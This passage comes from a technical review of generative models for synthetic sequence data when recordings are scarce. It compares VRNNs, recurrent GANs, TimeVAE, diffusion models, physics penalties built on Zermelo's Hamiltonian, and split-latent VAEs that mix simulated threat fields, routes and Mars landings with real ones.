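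Chung and colleagues measured that difference by also training a VRNN whose prior ignored the memory. They scored each model by the average log-probability it gave test recordings, where higher is better. The model with the learned prior scored 9,516 on read speech, against 9,188 for the other, and 21,332 against 19,638 on sounds such as coughs and laughter. On handwriting the scores were 1,354 and 1,353. These datasets contained thousands of recordings, and a learned prior adds another network to train, so the gain may not carry over to a set of 25 recordings.

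How useful a learned prior is also depends on the kind of hazard. The noise in the Worcester height equation has constant strength, which leaves a learned prior little to forecast. If gusts come in clusters, a learned prior can represent them directly by increasing σ_0 after a gust.

A VRNN can also stop using its latent variables, which is the recurrent form of posterior collapse. *Benchmarking Generative Latent Variable Models for Speech* (2022) points out that the memory update lets the model learn to ignore z_t and follow a fixed path from one observation to the next. A hazard generator with this fault would produce smooth hazards without flare-ups. If it ignored z_1 as well, every sample would be the same. Engineers can check for this as they would in a plain VAE, but at each time step.

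### Errors that build up

During training, a VRNN updates its memory with real observations, a practice called teacher forcing. During generation, it uses its own output instead, so any error in one map becomes part of the input for the next.

Suppose the decoder makes the bump 0.3 too high at every step, and each step multiplies the error it receives by a. After n steps the total error is 0.3 × (1 + a + a² + … + aⁿ⁻¹). In the toy, a is 0.8, so the error is 0.89 after four steps and 1.34 after ten, and it never exceeds 1.5. For a hazard that grows by a tenth at each step, a is 1.1, and the error is 1.39 after four steps and 4.78 after ten. Decoder errors therefore matter much less for the Worcester fields, which decay, than they would for a spreading fire.

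The calculation assumes that the decoder stays equally accurate, but its errors can lead it into conditions that no training recording covered, where it is likely to do worse. With only 25 recordings, even small errors can lead it into such conditions.

Training can prepare a model to handle its own mistakes. *Dynamical Variational Autoencoders* (2020), a review of VAEs for sequences, reports that models did significantly better at generation when they also trained on their own past output. They still did slightly worse than models given real observations in both training and testing, but real observations aren't available when generating new data. *Double projection for reconstructing dynamical systems* (2025) describes intermediate schemes, variants of teacher forcing that insert a real observation only at intervals or blend the real state with the generated one. Much larger models have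 the same problem, and *HelloWorld* (2026), a system that generates driving scenes, trains on deliberately corrupted histories and on histories it generated itself.

### Other sequence generators

Recurrent GANs were an early way to generate driving scenarios. Demetriou, Alfsvåg and colleagues (2020), in *A Deep Learning Framework for Generation and Analysis of Driving Scenario Trajectories*, used Volvo recordings of cars overtaking and cutting in ahead. Each trajectory gives the other car's position ten times a second for three to seven seconds. Their first generator was an RNN that received random numbers and the desired length. The second used a recurrent autoencoder to compress each trajectory into one list of numbers, and a GAN to generate new lists. The second failed on trajectories of up to seven seconds with standard GAN training, so the team switched to a more stable variant.

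To test for variety, the team matched each generated trajectory to its nearest real one and counted how many real trajectories had at least one match. The first generator covered 66 percent of the real trajectories and the stable version of the second covered 56 percent, while a separate set of real trajectories covered 87.5 percent. The first generator's trajectories were also noisier than real ones, and the second's were smoother. The team's analysis of unusual driving used 2,000 cut-ins, so the data were not scarce.

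TimeGAN, from 2019, adds a second training signal to a recurrent GAN. According to the survey *Generative adversarial networks in time series* (2021), its generator also learns to predict each step of a compressed real sequence from the previous step. Its developers tested it on sine waves, stock prices, household energy use and records of lung cancer treatment, and it outperformed earlier GANs for sequences.

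*TimeVAE* (Desai, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) has no recurrence. Its decoder produces the whole sequence at once, which prevents errors from feeding back. Engineers can build in known patterns, such as a trend or a daily cycle. Desai and colleagues trained a classifier to separate real from generated sequences and scored each generator by the classifier's accuracy minus 0.5, so 0 is ideal and 0.5 is the worst. TimeVAE scored 0.021 on sine waves, where TimeGAN scored 0.437, and both did very well on stock prices. They scored 0.381 and 0.387 on air-quality readings. On energy use they scored 0.498 and 0.499, which means the classifier recognised almost every fake. The full datasets had between 3,919 and 19,711 samples, and Desai and colleagues report that TimeVAE kept its advantage when they trained on smaller shares of them.

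*Synthetic Aircraft Trajectory Generation Using Time-Based VQ-VAE* (Murad and Ruocco, 2025) describes the most elaborate of these designs, which generates entire flights. The model splits each flight into slow and fast changes and compresses each part into a series of codes from a learned list, a step called vector quantisation. Two transformers, networks that relate every position in a sequence to every other, then learn which codes occur together. To make a new flight, they fill in a blank series, starting with the codes they predict most confidently.

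On the route from Amsterdam to Milan, this model matched held-back real flights much better than a VAE built from convolutional layers. The gap between real and generated flights in how each value depends on earlier ones was 5.6 for this model and 289 for the convolutional VAE. This dependence was also the plain VAE's weak point in the comparison by Huang and colleagues. But the generated flights varied less than real ones during the cruise, and some had implausibly high speeds. Murad and Ruocco do not say how many flights they trained on. Their source, the OpenSky Network, records large amounts of commercial traffic, whereas nobody has such an archive of smoke in one valley.

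### What happens with 25 sequences

Gonen, Pemper and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *Time Series Generation Under Data Scarcity*. They trained generators on only 10, 25 or 50 sequences from each of 12 datasets, including weather, river flow and air quality, and held back other real data for the comparison. The table gives the average classifier score, on the same scale as for TimeVAE. KoVAE is a recent VAE for sequences, and the last two models in the table are diffusion models.

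| Generator | 10 sequences | 25 sequences | 50 sequences | All data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeGAN | 0.382 | 0.376 | 0.367 | 0.379 |
| KoVAE | 0.427 | 0.407 | 0.397 | 0.356 |
| DiffusionTS | 0.362 | 0.338 | 0.313 | 0.203 |
| ImagenTime | 0.357 | 0.350 | 0.342 | 0.113 |

With 25 training sequences, the classifier could still tell real sequences from the best generator's output with 84 percent accuracy. The diffusion models beat the VAE at every training set size, which weakens the case for trying a VAE first when recordings are few. But their lead at 25 sequences was small compared with how far all four models were from producing realistic data, and it was large only when data was abundant. TimeGAN scored about the same with 10 sequences as with the full training set, so a shortage of data can't be its main problem.

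Models of driving data also depend on the number of training examples. *Multi-Agent Scenario Generation in Roundabouts with a Transformer-enhanced Conditional Variational Autoencoder* (2025) reports that its generator was realistic in most situations but did worse in those with few training samples. The Worcester VRNN produced hazards similar to the originals when trained on 50 recordings, but not when trained on 25.

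These generators learned physics only from the recordings. *Conditional Flow-VAE for Safety-Critical Traffic Scenario Generation* (2026) added simulated data to a small set of real recordings, which was enough to generate dangerous traffic situations at scale.

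## Penalising samples that break known equations

The generators described so far had to learn everything from recordings, including facts engineers already know, such as how wind carries a vehicle off course. A simple way to supply these facts is to add a loss term that grows when a sample violates a known equation. Computing the term needs only a generated sample and the equation, so training can check far more samples than anyone has recorded. In *Case Studies*, Bapat and colleagues tried this on Zermelo's problem of finding the fastest route through wind.

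### A quantity that is zero on every fastest route

On a fastest route, the time still needed to reach the destination falls by one second for every second flown. The Hamiltonian, a quantity from control theory, is one plus the rate at which this remaining time changes, so on a fastest route it is always 1 − 1 = 0.

The formula needs two more numbers, the costates p₁ and p₂, which give the change in remaining time if the vehicle shifts by one metre in each direction. Multiplying each costate by the vehicle's speed over the ground in that direction gives the rate of change:

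H = 1 + p₁(V cos u + w₁) + p₂(V sin u + w₂) = 0

As before, V is the vehicle's airspeed, u its heading, and w₁ and w₂ the wind at its position. The costates also depend on the heading:

tan u = p₂ / p₁

p₁ = −cos u / ν, p₂ = −sin u / ν, where ν = V + w₁ cos u + w₂ sin u

Suppose the drone has an airspeed of 10 m/s and travels north in a 6 m/s wind from the west, with r₁ pointing east and r₂ north. It steers partly into the wind, so cos u = −0.6, sin u = 0.8 and ν = 10 − 3.6 = 6.4. The costates are p₁ = 0.094 and p₂ = −0.125. Each metre of progress north saves 0.125 seconds, because the ground speed is 8 m/s, and each metre of drift east adds 0.094 seconds. The Hamiltonian is 1 + 0.094 × 0 − 0.125 × 8 = 0. Suppose a generated sample has the same costates but points the drone due north. The wind then carries it east at 6 m/s, and the Hamiltonian is 1 + 0.094 × 6 − 0.125 × 10 = 0.31. The sample's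 heading is inconsistent with its costates, and a penalty can detect this without a recording of the same flight.

### The extra term in the two losses

A sample in this study contains the position, heading and costates at 25 moments, along with the wind, so a program can compute the Hamiltonian at each moment. The GAN's generator trains on the loss

L = E[(D(G(z)) − 1)² + α₁‖H‖² + α₂‖tan u − p₂/p₁‖²]

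G(z) is the sample made from the latent vector z, and D is the discriminator's output, which is close to 1 for samples it classifies as real. The squared double bars mean the sum of squares over the 25 moments, and α₁ and α₂ are weights. The first term rewards samples that pass as real, and the other two penalise violations of the equations.

For the VAE, Bapat and colleagues added only the Hamiltonian:

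L = E[(x − x̂)² + α₁KL + α₂‖H‖²]

Here x̂ is the reconstruction of recording x, and KL is the usual KL divergence term. The VAE's penalty applies to these reconstructions, whereas the GAN's applies to samples generated from random latent vectors. The VAE therefore loses part of the method's advantage, because with 500 recordings the penalty constrains the decoder only in the regions of latent space where the encoder places those recordings.

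### GANs that obeyed the equations and collapsed

Bapat and colleagues trained three GANs on 3,000 computed routes between the same two endpoints: a plain GAN, one with the Hamiltonian term, and one with both equation terms. They drew 1,000 samples from each. The table shows the average violation of each equation, where 0 is ideal.

| GAN | H = 0 | tan u = p₂/p₁ | Costate formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
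| Plain | 81.89 | 3.387 | 303.2 |
| With Hamiltonian term | 1.279 | 1.526 | 112.3 |
| With both terms | 2.399 | 0.0050 | 0.1095 |

The plain GAN is a weak baseline because its training did not correct its winds, headings or costates. The team could not train a discriminator on all 175 numbers in a sample, so it gave the discriminator only the 50 that describe positions.

The loss for the GAN with both terms did not contain the costate formulas, but they follow from the two equations it did contain. If tan u = p₂/p₁, then p₁ = k cos u and p₂ = k sin u for some k, and the Hamiltonian is 1 + kν. This is zero only when k = −1/ν, which gives the costate formulas. A generator that closely satisfies those two equations will therefore almost always satisfy the costate formulas too, so the last column is not evidence that the GAN learned something beyond its loss.

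The GAN with both terms also produced almost no variety. Its samples had a variance of 0.496 along the first principal axis, one of a few directions that together summarise most of the data, while the training data had a variance of 161.9. On the next two axes, the variances were 3.4 against 1,407 and 0.12 against 1,212. This is severe mode collapse, and the complexity of the data can't explain it. In the example winds that Bapat and colleagues show, the air moves along a single direction at a speed proportional to the distance from a line, so two numbers determine the whole field.

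The equation terms can't prevent such a collapse because they assess each sample separately. A straight route through calm air satisfies all the equations, so a generator that produced nothing else would have a penalty of zero, and planners would be tested only in calm air. Only the discriminator can push the generator towards variety, and here it failed. When the team replaced its squared-error losses with the cross-entropy losses more common in GANs, the equation-aware GANs collapsed in a way the team could not fix.

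### VAEs that kept their variety

The VAEs did better. Bapat and colleagues trained a plain VAE and one with the Hamiltonian term, first on 4,000 routes and then on 500.

| Average violation | Plain, 4,000 routes | With Hamiltonian term, 4,000 routes | Plain, 500 routes | With Hamiltonian term, 500 routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H = 0 | 6.769 | 1.760 | 11.98 | 7.893 |
| tan u = p₂/p₁ | 4.223 | 4.167 | 4.106 | 3.892 |
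| Costate formulas | 40.56 | 16.51 | 123.9 | 132.8 |

The Hamiltonian figures are sums over 25 moments. With 4,000 routes, the penalty reduced the typical error at each moment from about 0.52 to 0.27. An error of 0.27 means the remaining time changes at a rate that is off by about a quarter from the correct one second per second, which is still large for a route that should be optimal. The loss did not include the relation between heading and costates, and the penalty barely changed it.

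The equation-aware VAE also kept most of the variety in the data. Its variance along the three principal axes was 8 to 16 percent below that of the training routes, compared with 11 to 21 percent for the plain VAE. But some samples were far worse than average. The worst sample from the equation-aware VAE had a Hamiltonian violation of 55.3, almost the same as the plain VAE's 56.4. Engineers could use the equation to find and discard such samples, provided they check that they aren't also discarding a particular kind of weather.

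With 500 routes, the Hamiltonian violation fell by a third, but the violation of the costate formulas rose slightly, and the two VAEs' samples had similar distributions when plotted. Bapat and colleagues concluded that a penalty alone may not be enough when data are scarce. Even 500 routes is twenty times the 25 recordings in the wildfire example. The plain VAE also had one more hidden layer than the penalised one, so the penalty may not account for every difference between them.

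A generator can therefore obey the equations without resembling the data, or the reverse, so accepting one requires checking both. The GAN with both terms satisfied two of its equations closely but produced almost the same sample every time. The plain VAE trained on 4,000 routes kept most of the variance, but its routes broke the equations.

Even a perfect score on all three indices would not prove that a route is the fastest. Substituting the costate formulas into the Hamiltonian gives zero for any heading at all, so a drone that zigzagged at random would pass if its costates matched its headings. The condition that rules this out describes how the heading must turn as the wind changes from place to place:

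du/dt = (∂w₂/∂r₁) sin²u − (∂w₁/∂r₂) cos²u + (∂w₁/∂r₁ − ∂w₂/∂r₂) sin u cos u

Bapat and colleagues used this equation to compute the training routes, but not in the penalties or indices. They did compare some generated routes with the true fastest ones, and the equation-aware VAE's flight times were closer to the optimum.

An engineer who trusts the equations can instead generate only the wind and compute the fastest route through it with a numerical solver, so that the route obeys the equations to the solver's precision. The engineer still doesn't know which winds occur or how often, and the Hamiltonian contains no information about that. A penalty is more useful when it enforces an equation for the environment itself, such as one for the spread of heat or the flow of water.

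### Why the penalty fails on noisy data

In the wind experiments every training route satisfied the equations, because Bapat and colleagues assumed a perfect model. They dropped this assumption for the least-exposure problem and could not make the penalty work. The Hamiltonian for that problem is

H = c(r) + λ + V(p₁ cos u + p₂ sin u)

with c and λ as before. It is zero along any route planned with the same λ, but the training routes came from planners with a larger λ than the simulator's value of 1. Along a route planned with λ = 5, the simulator's Hamiltonian is 1 − 5 = −4 at every moment.

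The reconstruction term is therefore lowest when the generator produces a Hamiltonian of −4, and the penalty is lowest when the Hamiltonian is zero. If both terms acted only on the Hamiltonian and had equal weight, training would settle at −2, the value for a planner with λ = 3, which matches neither the recorded vehicle nor the simulated one.

Penalising samples that break an equation also suppresses random disturbances. In the earlier one-bump example, a flare-up raised the height to 6 where the equation predicted 4.39, and the penalty treats the extra 1.61 as an error. With equal weights on the recording and the equation, the best compromise is a height of 5.2, so the generator reproduces half of the flare-up. Halving every deviation across many recordings cuts the variance due to disturbances to a quarter. The generated hazards would look physically correct but be too calm, so a planner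 would pass tests on them too easily. A smaller weight on the equation preserves more of the disturbances but enforces the physics less strongly.

Ballentine and colleagues make the same objection to physics-informed neural networks in general, which depend on the assumed equations being accurate. They list friction, drag, actuator delays and structural bending as effects that simple equations leave out. Bapat and colleagues responded by dropping the penalty and training on both simulated and recorded routes, with some latent variables reserved for the recorded data.

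### A decoder with an equation inside

Engineers can also put the equation inside the decoder and let a neural network correct it. *Physics-Integrated Variational Autoencoders for Robust and Interpretable Generative Modeling* (Takeishi and Kalousis, 2021) describes a VAE in which some latent variables are physical parameters. In one example, a pendulum, the decoder contains the known effect of gravity, and a neural network learns the friction and the outside force. A flexible network could learn the whole motion and make the physics irrelevant, so the loss penalises the difference between the full model and a version with only the physics.

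Spitieris, Murad and colleagues (2025), in *PIGPVAE*, applied a similar design to very small datasets of indoor temperatures. Their physical model is Newton's law of cooling:

T(t) = (T₀ − Tₛ) exp(−kt) + Tₛ

T₀ is the starting temperature, Tₛ is the temperature of the heating or cooling system, and k sets how fast the room's temperature approaches Tₛ. The bump heights in the threat field decay exponentially in the same way. The encoder estimates k for each recording in place of the usual latent variables, so this part of the decoder has no trainable parameters that could overfit.

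Real rooms don't follow the law exactly, because walls store heat and people move around. The decoder therefore adds a correction, which a neural network computes from a random curve. This curve is drawn from a Gaussian process, a distribution over curves in which values at neighbouring times are similar. The loss includes a penalty α‖x − x_phy‖², where x is the recording and x_phy is the curve from Newton's law alone. The penalty keeps the law as close to the data as possible while still allowing the correction, so noise in the recordings does less harm than with a strict equation penalty. The team trained α along with the other settings, which is risky because a smaller α always lowers the loss, so training tends to weaken the penalty unless something limits it.

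The dataset had 29 heating curves and 28 cooling curves, each with 24 readings, and the team trained on about 20 of each kind. In a harder test, they removed every curve that started below 20 °C, which left nine heating curves, and then generated curves that started below that temperature. The table shows the average gap between the temperature distributions of real and generated heating curves at each time, where lower is better.

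| Generator | 20 training curves | 9 training curves, all starting at 20 °C or above |
|---|---|---|
| TimeGAN | 0.0360 | 0.0603 |
| Gaussian-process VAE without physics | 0.0235 | 0.0610 |
| Newton's law alone | 0.0615 | 0.0571 |
| PIGPVAE | 0.0165 | 0.0259 |

Newton's law alone gave curves that were too regular, and the VAE without physics produced some heating curves that rose and then fell. Combining the two did best in both tests. The second test is stronger evidence because most of its comparison curves were new to the models. The first test's comparison set included the training curves, so a generator that copied them would also have scored well. The physical model can start from an unrecorded temperature because its formula takes the starting temperature as an input.

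These were real measurements, about as many as a small flight campaign might yield, so they are more relevant to scarce data than the wind experiments. But a temperature curve has 24 numbers and follows a simple law, while a threat field has thousands of numbers at each moment. The computation the Gaussian process requires also grows with the cube of the sequence length, so doubling the number of time steps multiplies it by eight. Spitieris and colleagues point to approximations that reduce this computation.

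### Equation penalties in diffusion models

A diffusion model learns from samples with added noise, and a noisy sample can't satisfy a physical equation. The program therefore estimates the clean sample and applies the penalty to that estimate. The estimate tends to be an average of all the clean samples that could have produced the noisy one, and this average may break the equation even if every sample in it is valid.

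*PILD* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reduces this error by estimating the clean sample in a way that averages less, and by weakening the penalty when violations vary widely. It also penalises the size of a violation instead of its square, so a few outliers in the data have less influence. This penalty cut the error in predicting the density of a plasma by 34 percent, compared with 16 percent for a squared penalty. On noisy measurements of the forces on a racing car's tyres, the reductions were only 4 and 1.5 percent. Zeng and colleagues assume that real measurements obey the equations apart from noise, and they warn that data which violate the equations will mislead the training.

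*Self-Augmented Diffusion Guidance for Physics-Informed Generation* (2026) describes a method that trains an ordinary diffusion model, whose samples look plausible but break the equations, and then steers a second model away from such samples. The method uses no penalty term, but it too assumes that the original data satisfy the equations.

*PHDME* (Tan, Givens and colleagues, 2026) presents the most relevant diffusion method for scarce recordings, tested with only 20 observed trajectories per simulated system. The method requires only the general form of the equations, which describes how energy moves through a system and how friction removes it. It learns the rest from data, using a Gaussian process to learn the energy function. (This function is also called the Hamiltonian, but it is not the Hamiltonian in Zermelo's problem.) The fitted model then produces 10,000 training trajectories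 for the diffusion model and supplies the equation for the penalty. The penalty is weaker at points where the Gaussian process estimates that its own uncertainty is high. This reduces the harm from a wrong equation, at least where the estimated uncertainty reflects the model's real errors.

Tan and colleagues compared the method with a plain diffusion model on three systems. Its squared error was 28 percent lower for a simulated vibrating string, 11 percent lower for simulated shallow water, and 4 percent higher for a real spring filmed with a high-speed camera. A third model, with a penalty only for simple constraints such as the string's fixed ends, did worse than the plain model on all three systems. The gains on the simulated systems come partly from the extra training trajectories, not just the penalty. All three tests scored forecasts from a known starting state, and a model can do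 well on them without producing the range of starting states and disturbances that a planner will meet.

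## Dividing the latent variables between simulated and real data

Bapat and colleagues use the equations to simulate many extra samples, rather than penalising samples that break them. They train one generator on the simulated and real samples together and set aside some latent variables for whatever the simulator leaves out.

For threat fields, the simulated samples come from the height equation with the noise set to zero. The program picks random starting heights, computes how they decay, and turns them into maps. Bapat and colleagues call the result a support dataset, and enlarging it takes almost no computation. Twenty-five recordings with four bumps each contain 100 bumps, while a thousand simulated hazards contain 4,000. The simulated set therefore covers many more positions and sizes of bump, but only the recordings contain random disturbances.

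The method divides the latent variables into shared variables, which describe both real and simulated samples, and private variables, which describe only real ones. In the earlier one-bump example, a fire started at a height of 8, the equation predicted a height of 4.39 after three hours, and a flare-up raised it to 6. Ideally, the shared variables would encode the starting height, from which the decoder can compute the 4.39, and a private variable would encode the extra 1.61. The decoder would then need the recordings only to learn about disturbances.

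In *Case Studies*, Bapat and colleagues argue that the private group can be small because its role is narrow, and that a small group is less likely to overfit. In their experiments, however, the two groups are the same size.

### Training and sampling

The encoder gives each sample two clouds, one for the shared variables and one for the private variables. The decoder receives a point from each, joined into one latent vector. Training lowers the loss

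L = E[ ‖x − x̂‖² + D(N(μ_s, σ_s²) ‖ N(0, 1)) + k(x) D(N(μ_p, σ_p²) ‖ N(0, 1)) ]

The average covers the real and simulated samples together. The subscripts s and p stand for shared and private. The switch k(x) equals 1 for a real sample and 0 for a simulated one, so only real samples affect the KL term for the private variables. For example, a real recording with a reconstruction error of 1, a shared divergence of 0.6 and a private divergence of 0.82 has a loss of 2.42. A simulated sample with the same error and shared divergence has a loss of 1.6.

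To generate a sample, the program draws both the shared and the private latent variables at random. The split VRNN draws 20 of each at every time step.

Because the two draws are independent, the generator can combine disturbances it learned from the recordings with a fire that only the simulator produced. This makes the method attractive for small datasets, but it can also lose a real link between the size of a fire and the size of its disturbance. Suppose half of all fires are small and vary by 0.5, the other half are large and vary by 2, and variations up and down are equally likely. A large fire with a flare-up of 2 then occurs in a quarter of real cases. If the generator picks the size of the disturbance independently of the size of the fire, it produces this combination in only an eighth of cases. The decoder can avoid this error by scaling the disturbance to the fire, but it can learn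 to do so only from the recordings.

### Two printed formulas that disagree

The loss above follows the written descriptions in the March 2025 threat-field paper and the August 2025 *Case Studies*. The formulas printed in the two papers differ from this loss and from each other. Both use a switch that equals 0 for real samples and 1 for simulated ones, the opposite of k(x). The March formula applies the switch to the private variables' KL term, and the August formula to the shared variables' term. The table lists the KL terms each version includes.

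| | Shared, real sample | Shared, simulated sample | Private, real sample | Private, simulated sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written descriptions | yes | yes | yes | no |
| March 2025 formula | yes | yes | no | yes |
| August 2025 formula | no | yes | yes | yes |

Under the March formula, the encoder could put a recording's private code anywhere and shrink the distribution around it to a point without penalty. The model could then use the private variables to memorise each of the 25 recordings in places that random draws rarely reach. A standard normal variable exceeds 3 only once in about 740 draws. Most draws land near zero, where the simulated samples would be, so the decoder would mostly generate noiseless hazards that are too calm for a test.

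The August formula would penalize real routes for using the private variables but not the shared ones. The encoder would then learn to avoid the private variables, and the division of work between the two sets would disappear. The formula also appears to count the reconstruction error only for real routes. If so, the decoder would never learn to rebuild a simulated route, and it would learn no physics from the simulated data.

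Both formulas are probably misprints. Bapat and colleagues write that the private variables learn from the real data exactly as a VRNN does, and a VRNN needs the KL term that the March formula switches off for real data. In *Case Studies*, they found that too many simulated routes made the output resemble the simulator, which could not happen if the decoder learned nothing from those routes. Anyone who wants to reuse the method should check the loss in the sample code that the team published with *Case Studies*.

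### Threat fields from 25 or 50 recordings

In the threat-field study, Bapat and colleagues drew 25 or 50 hazards from their pool of 500 to serve as real data. They compared the split VRNN with a plain VRNN, which learned only from the real data, and with a split VAE, which learned from both real and simulated data but had no memory. The split VAE uses a convolutional network, which detects local patterns, and compresses a hazard's four maps together into 16 latent variables.

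With 50 recordings, the plain VRNN and the split VRNN both produced hazards similar to the pool. The split VAE's samples were nearly all alike, and most of their means and variances were off by a factor of ten or more. With 25 recordings, the plain VRNN failed as well. The team judged that the split VRNN's hazards were still similar to the pool, although their variance along the first principal axis was more than three times the pool's.

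The split VRNN's hazards also faded over the four time steps, as expected from the matrix A, while the plain VRNN's did not clearly fade. The 25 recordings contain this fading too, so the simulated samples probably explain the difference. Sequences of ten steps gave a similar result. The team concluded that the split VRNN significantly outperforms the plain one when data are scarce, and called this a promising basis for longer-term research.

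The comparison does not show how much of the gain comes from dividing the latent variables. Nobody trained a VRNN on the mixed data without the division, so the extra samples alone might explain the improvement. The split VRNN also had three hidden layers in its encoder and decoder and 40 latent variables per step, compared with one and 16 in the plain VRNN. The split VAE's failure at least suggests that the division does not help much with moving hazards if the generator has no memory.

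The simulator was also nearly perfect, because it used the matrix that produced the "real" hazards. A team with 25 recordings of smoke would have to estimate that matrix first.

### Routes from a simulator with the wrong priorities

*Case Studies* includes a test with a worse simulator, which plans least-exposure routes with λ = 1, while the observed vehicles use λ = 2, 5 or 10. Bapat and colleagues trained the split VAE on 200 observed and 200 simulated routes, and a plain VAE on the 200 observed routes alone. They drew 1,000 samples from each model.

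The table compares the two on roughness and equation error. Roughness measures how jagged the routes are. The equation error is the violation of the condition H = 0, calculated with the observed vehicle's own λ, and lower is better.

| λ of the observed vehicle | Roughness, plain VAE | Roughness, split VAE | Equation error, plain VAE | Equation error, split VAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.188 | 0.417 | 1.911 | 1.415 |
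| 5 | 5.366 | 0.560 | 7.364 | 6.303 |
| 10 | 3.051 | 0.672 | 5.891 | 6.466 |

The split VAE's routes were five to ten times smoother when λ was 2 or 5 and more than four times smoother when it was 10. This is an improvement, because a vehicle that follows the equations of motion does not move in kinks. But a generator that produced only straight lines would be smoother still, and the team does not report the roughness of the observed routes for comparison.

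The equation error improved much less. It fell by 26 percent at λ = 2 and by 14 percent at λ = 5, then rose by 10 percent at λ = 10. That increase is only about 1.6 times the sampling error expected with 1,000 samples, so it may be chance. It could also be real, because λ = 10 is furthest from the simulator's λ of 1, and training on the simulated routes may have given the generator the wrong priorities.

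The synthetic routes also varied much less than the observed ones. The next table gives their variance along the three principal axes at λ = 5, as a share of the observed routes' variance.

| | Axis 1 | Axis 2 | Axis 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain VAE | 37% | 27% | 22% |
| Split VAE | 34% | 61% | 54% |

The split VAE did about twice as well as the plain VAE on the second and third axes and slightly worse on the first, where two thirds of the variance was missing. The kurtosis on the first axis was 7.5 for the observed routes, so a few were far from the rest. It was 2.8 for the split VAE and 3.1 for the plain VAE, close to the 3 of a normal distribution, so both largely failed to reproduce the extreme routes. If the split VAE's values on this axis are normally distributed, only about one in 1,700 is more than two observed standard deviations from their mean. The team writes that both VAEs captured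 the statistical properties of the three main axes, but these figures support that only for the general location of the data.

### How many simulated samples to add

Bapat and colleagues report that the number of simulated routes was crucial. Too many made the split VAE's output resemble the simulated routes instead of the observed ones, and too few made training go poorly. They settled on equal numbers of simulated and observed routes.

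The decoder is trained on both kinds of sample, and minimizing squared error moves its output towards their average. Suppose the observed fires reach a height of 6 after three hours, the simulated ones reach 4.39, and the private variables do not yet distinguish them. With 200 samples of each, the best output is 5.2. With 200 observed and 1,000 simulated samples it is 4.66, and with 25 and 1,000 it is 4.43, close to the simulated value. If the private variables separated the two kinds perfectly, the decoder would not need to average them, so the need to balance the two kinds of sample suggests that the separation is incomplete.

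The simulated samples also affect how often each kind of hazard occurs in the training set. An engineer chooses the starting conditions for the simulator, perhaps making half the fires large so that the generator learns about them. If a tenth of the recorded fires are large, then large fires make up 49 percent of a training set with 25 recorded and 1,000 simulated fires, and 30 percent of an equal mixture. A generator that matches its training set will produce too many large fires in both cases, so a planner tested on them would face harder conditions than it will meet in service.

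Engineers can give the real samples more weight. With 25 recordings and 1,000 simulations, weighting each recording 40 times as heavily would balance the two sets, but it would also increase the reward for memorising the recordings. Engineers can also put both kinds of sample into every batch, the small group of samples that a training step uses. Otherwise, 78 percent of random batches of ten would contain no recording. *Case Studies* mentions both reweighting and rebalancing. It also describes the split design as tolerant of imbalance, which is hard to reconcile with the need for an optimal mixture.

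Finding the right mixture takes trial and error, and each trial needs real data for comparison. Bapat and colleagues had a pool of 1,000 observed routes, but a team with 25 recordings can hardly spare any.

### Linear systems with up to 100 dimensions

*Case Studies* also tests the split VAE on systems with no route or Hamiltonian. Their equation is the height equation for threat fields with 10 or 100 quantities instead of four. For the observed data, Bapat and colleagues added uniformly distributed noise. Engineers usually assume normally distributed noise, so a generator built to assume it in advance would model this noise incorrectly.

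They built two 10-dimensional systems and one 100-dimensional system with random matrices, and computed 500 noisy trajectories of 1,001 steps for each. A sample from the largest system has 100,100 numbers. The split VAE also received noiseless trajectories with the same starting points. The table gives the variance of 1,000 generated samples along the three principal axes, as a share of the observed data's variance.

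| System | Plain VAE | Split VAE |
|---|---|---|
| 10 dimensions, first | 0.06%, 0.05%, 0.09% | 59%, 97%, 442% |
| 10 dimensions, second | 926%, 1.8%, 0.7% | 1,178%, 309%, 434% |
| 100 dimensions | below 0.01% on all three | 40%, 76%, 151% |

The plain VAE produced almost the same sample every time for two of the systems, and for the other its samples lay nearly on a line. The split VAE kept substantial variety in all three, although its variance was 3 to 12 times too large in the second system. The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of the split, because the team describes adding layer normalisation, which keeps the values inside a network in a stable range, only to the split VAE. Without it, the plain VAE may have failed because its training was unstable, and 500 trajectories might have been enough for a better-tuned version.

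The team also calculated how much of each trajectory's rate of change the noiseless equation fails to explain:

‖dq/dt − Aq‖² / ‖dq/dt‖²

Here q is the list of 10 or 100 quantities. The observed data scored as high as 87 to 88, apparently in percent, because noise dominates the change from one step to the next. A good generator should match this score rather than reach zero. The split VAE scored 92 and 138 on the two smaller systems and 146 on the largest, and the plain VAE scored 111, 149 and 258. A score above 100 means that the equation predicts the motion worse than assuming no change. The split VAE was close to the observed data on only one of the three systems.

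### Separate decoders for a Mars lander

Ballentine, Bapat and Cowlagi designed a new generator for their Mars lander after mixing 1,000 simulated landings directly with 25 real ones had made the controller perform much worse. The generator, which they call a mutual-information split VAE, has separate decoders for real and simulated landings, so the simulated landings can't pull the output for real ones towards themselves.

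One encoder produces a private code, z₁ for a real landing or z₂ for a simulated one. Another encoder produces a shared code z for every landing. The real decoder rebuilds real landings from z₁ and z, and the simulated decoder rebuilds simulated ones from z₂ and z. The loss is

L = ‖x_r − x̂_r‖² + ‖x_m − x̂_m‖² + λ₁D₁ + λ₂D₂ + λ₄D + βI(z₁, z₂)

Here x_r is a real landing and x_m is a simulated one. D₁, D₂ and D are the KL terms for z₁, z₂ and z, and the λs and β are weights. The KL term for z₂ compares it with a normal distribution centred on 1 instead of 0, which helps keep the two private codes apart. The printed formula subtracts the KL terms and the last term, which would favour codes far from their intended distributions. The version here adds them instead, to match the purpose that Ballentine and colleagues describe. They plan to derive the loss formally in future work.

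The last term is the mutual information between the private codes, which measures how much can be learned about one code from the other and is zero when they are independent. For two normally distributed variables with correlation ρ, it is −½ ln(1 − ρ²), which gives 0.14 for a correlation of 0.5 and 0.83 for 0.9. The team estimated it from a running average of the codes' covariances. The term penalizes the two private codes for containing the same information, but it does not penalize overlap between a private code and the shared one.

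The team pairs each of the few real private codes with many different shared codes to widen the range of latent vectors. Twenty-five private codes can thus produce a thousand distinct latent vectors. But when the two codes come from different landings, no recording exists for the combination, so the loss cannot measure whether the decoder's output is right.

The team trained this generator on 1,000 simulated landings plus either 25 or 1,000 real ones, and trained a plain VAE on the real landings alone. Adding more than 1,000 simulated landings made no significant difference. Each landing consists of 100 time steps, each with the lander's position, angle, speeds and thruster commands.

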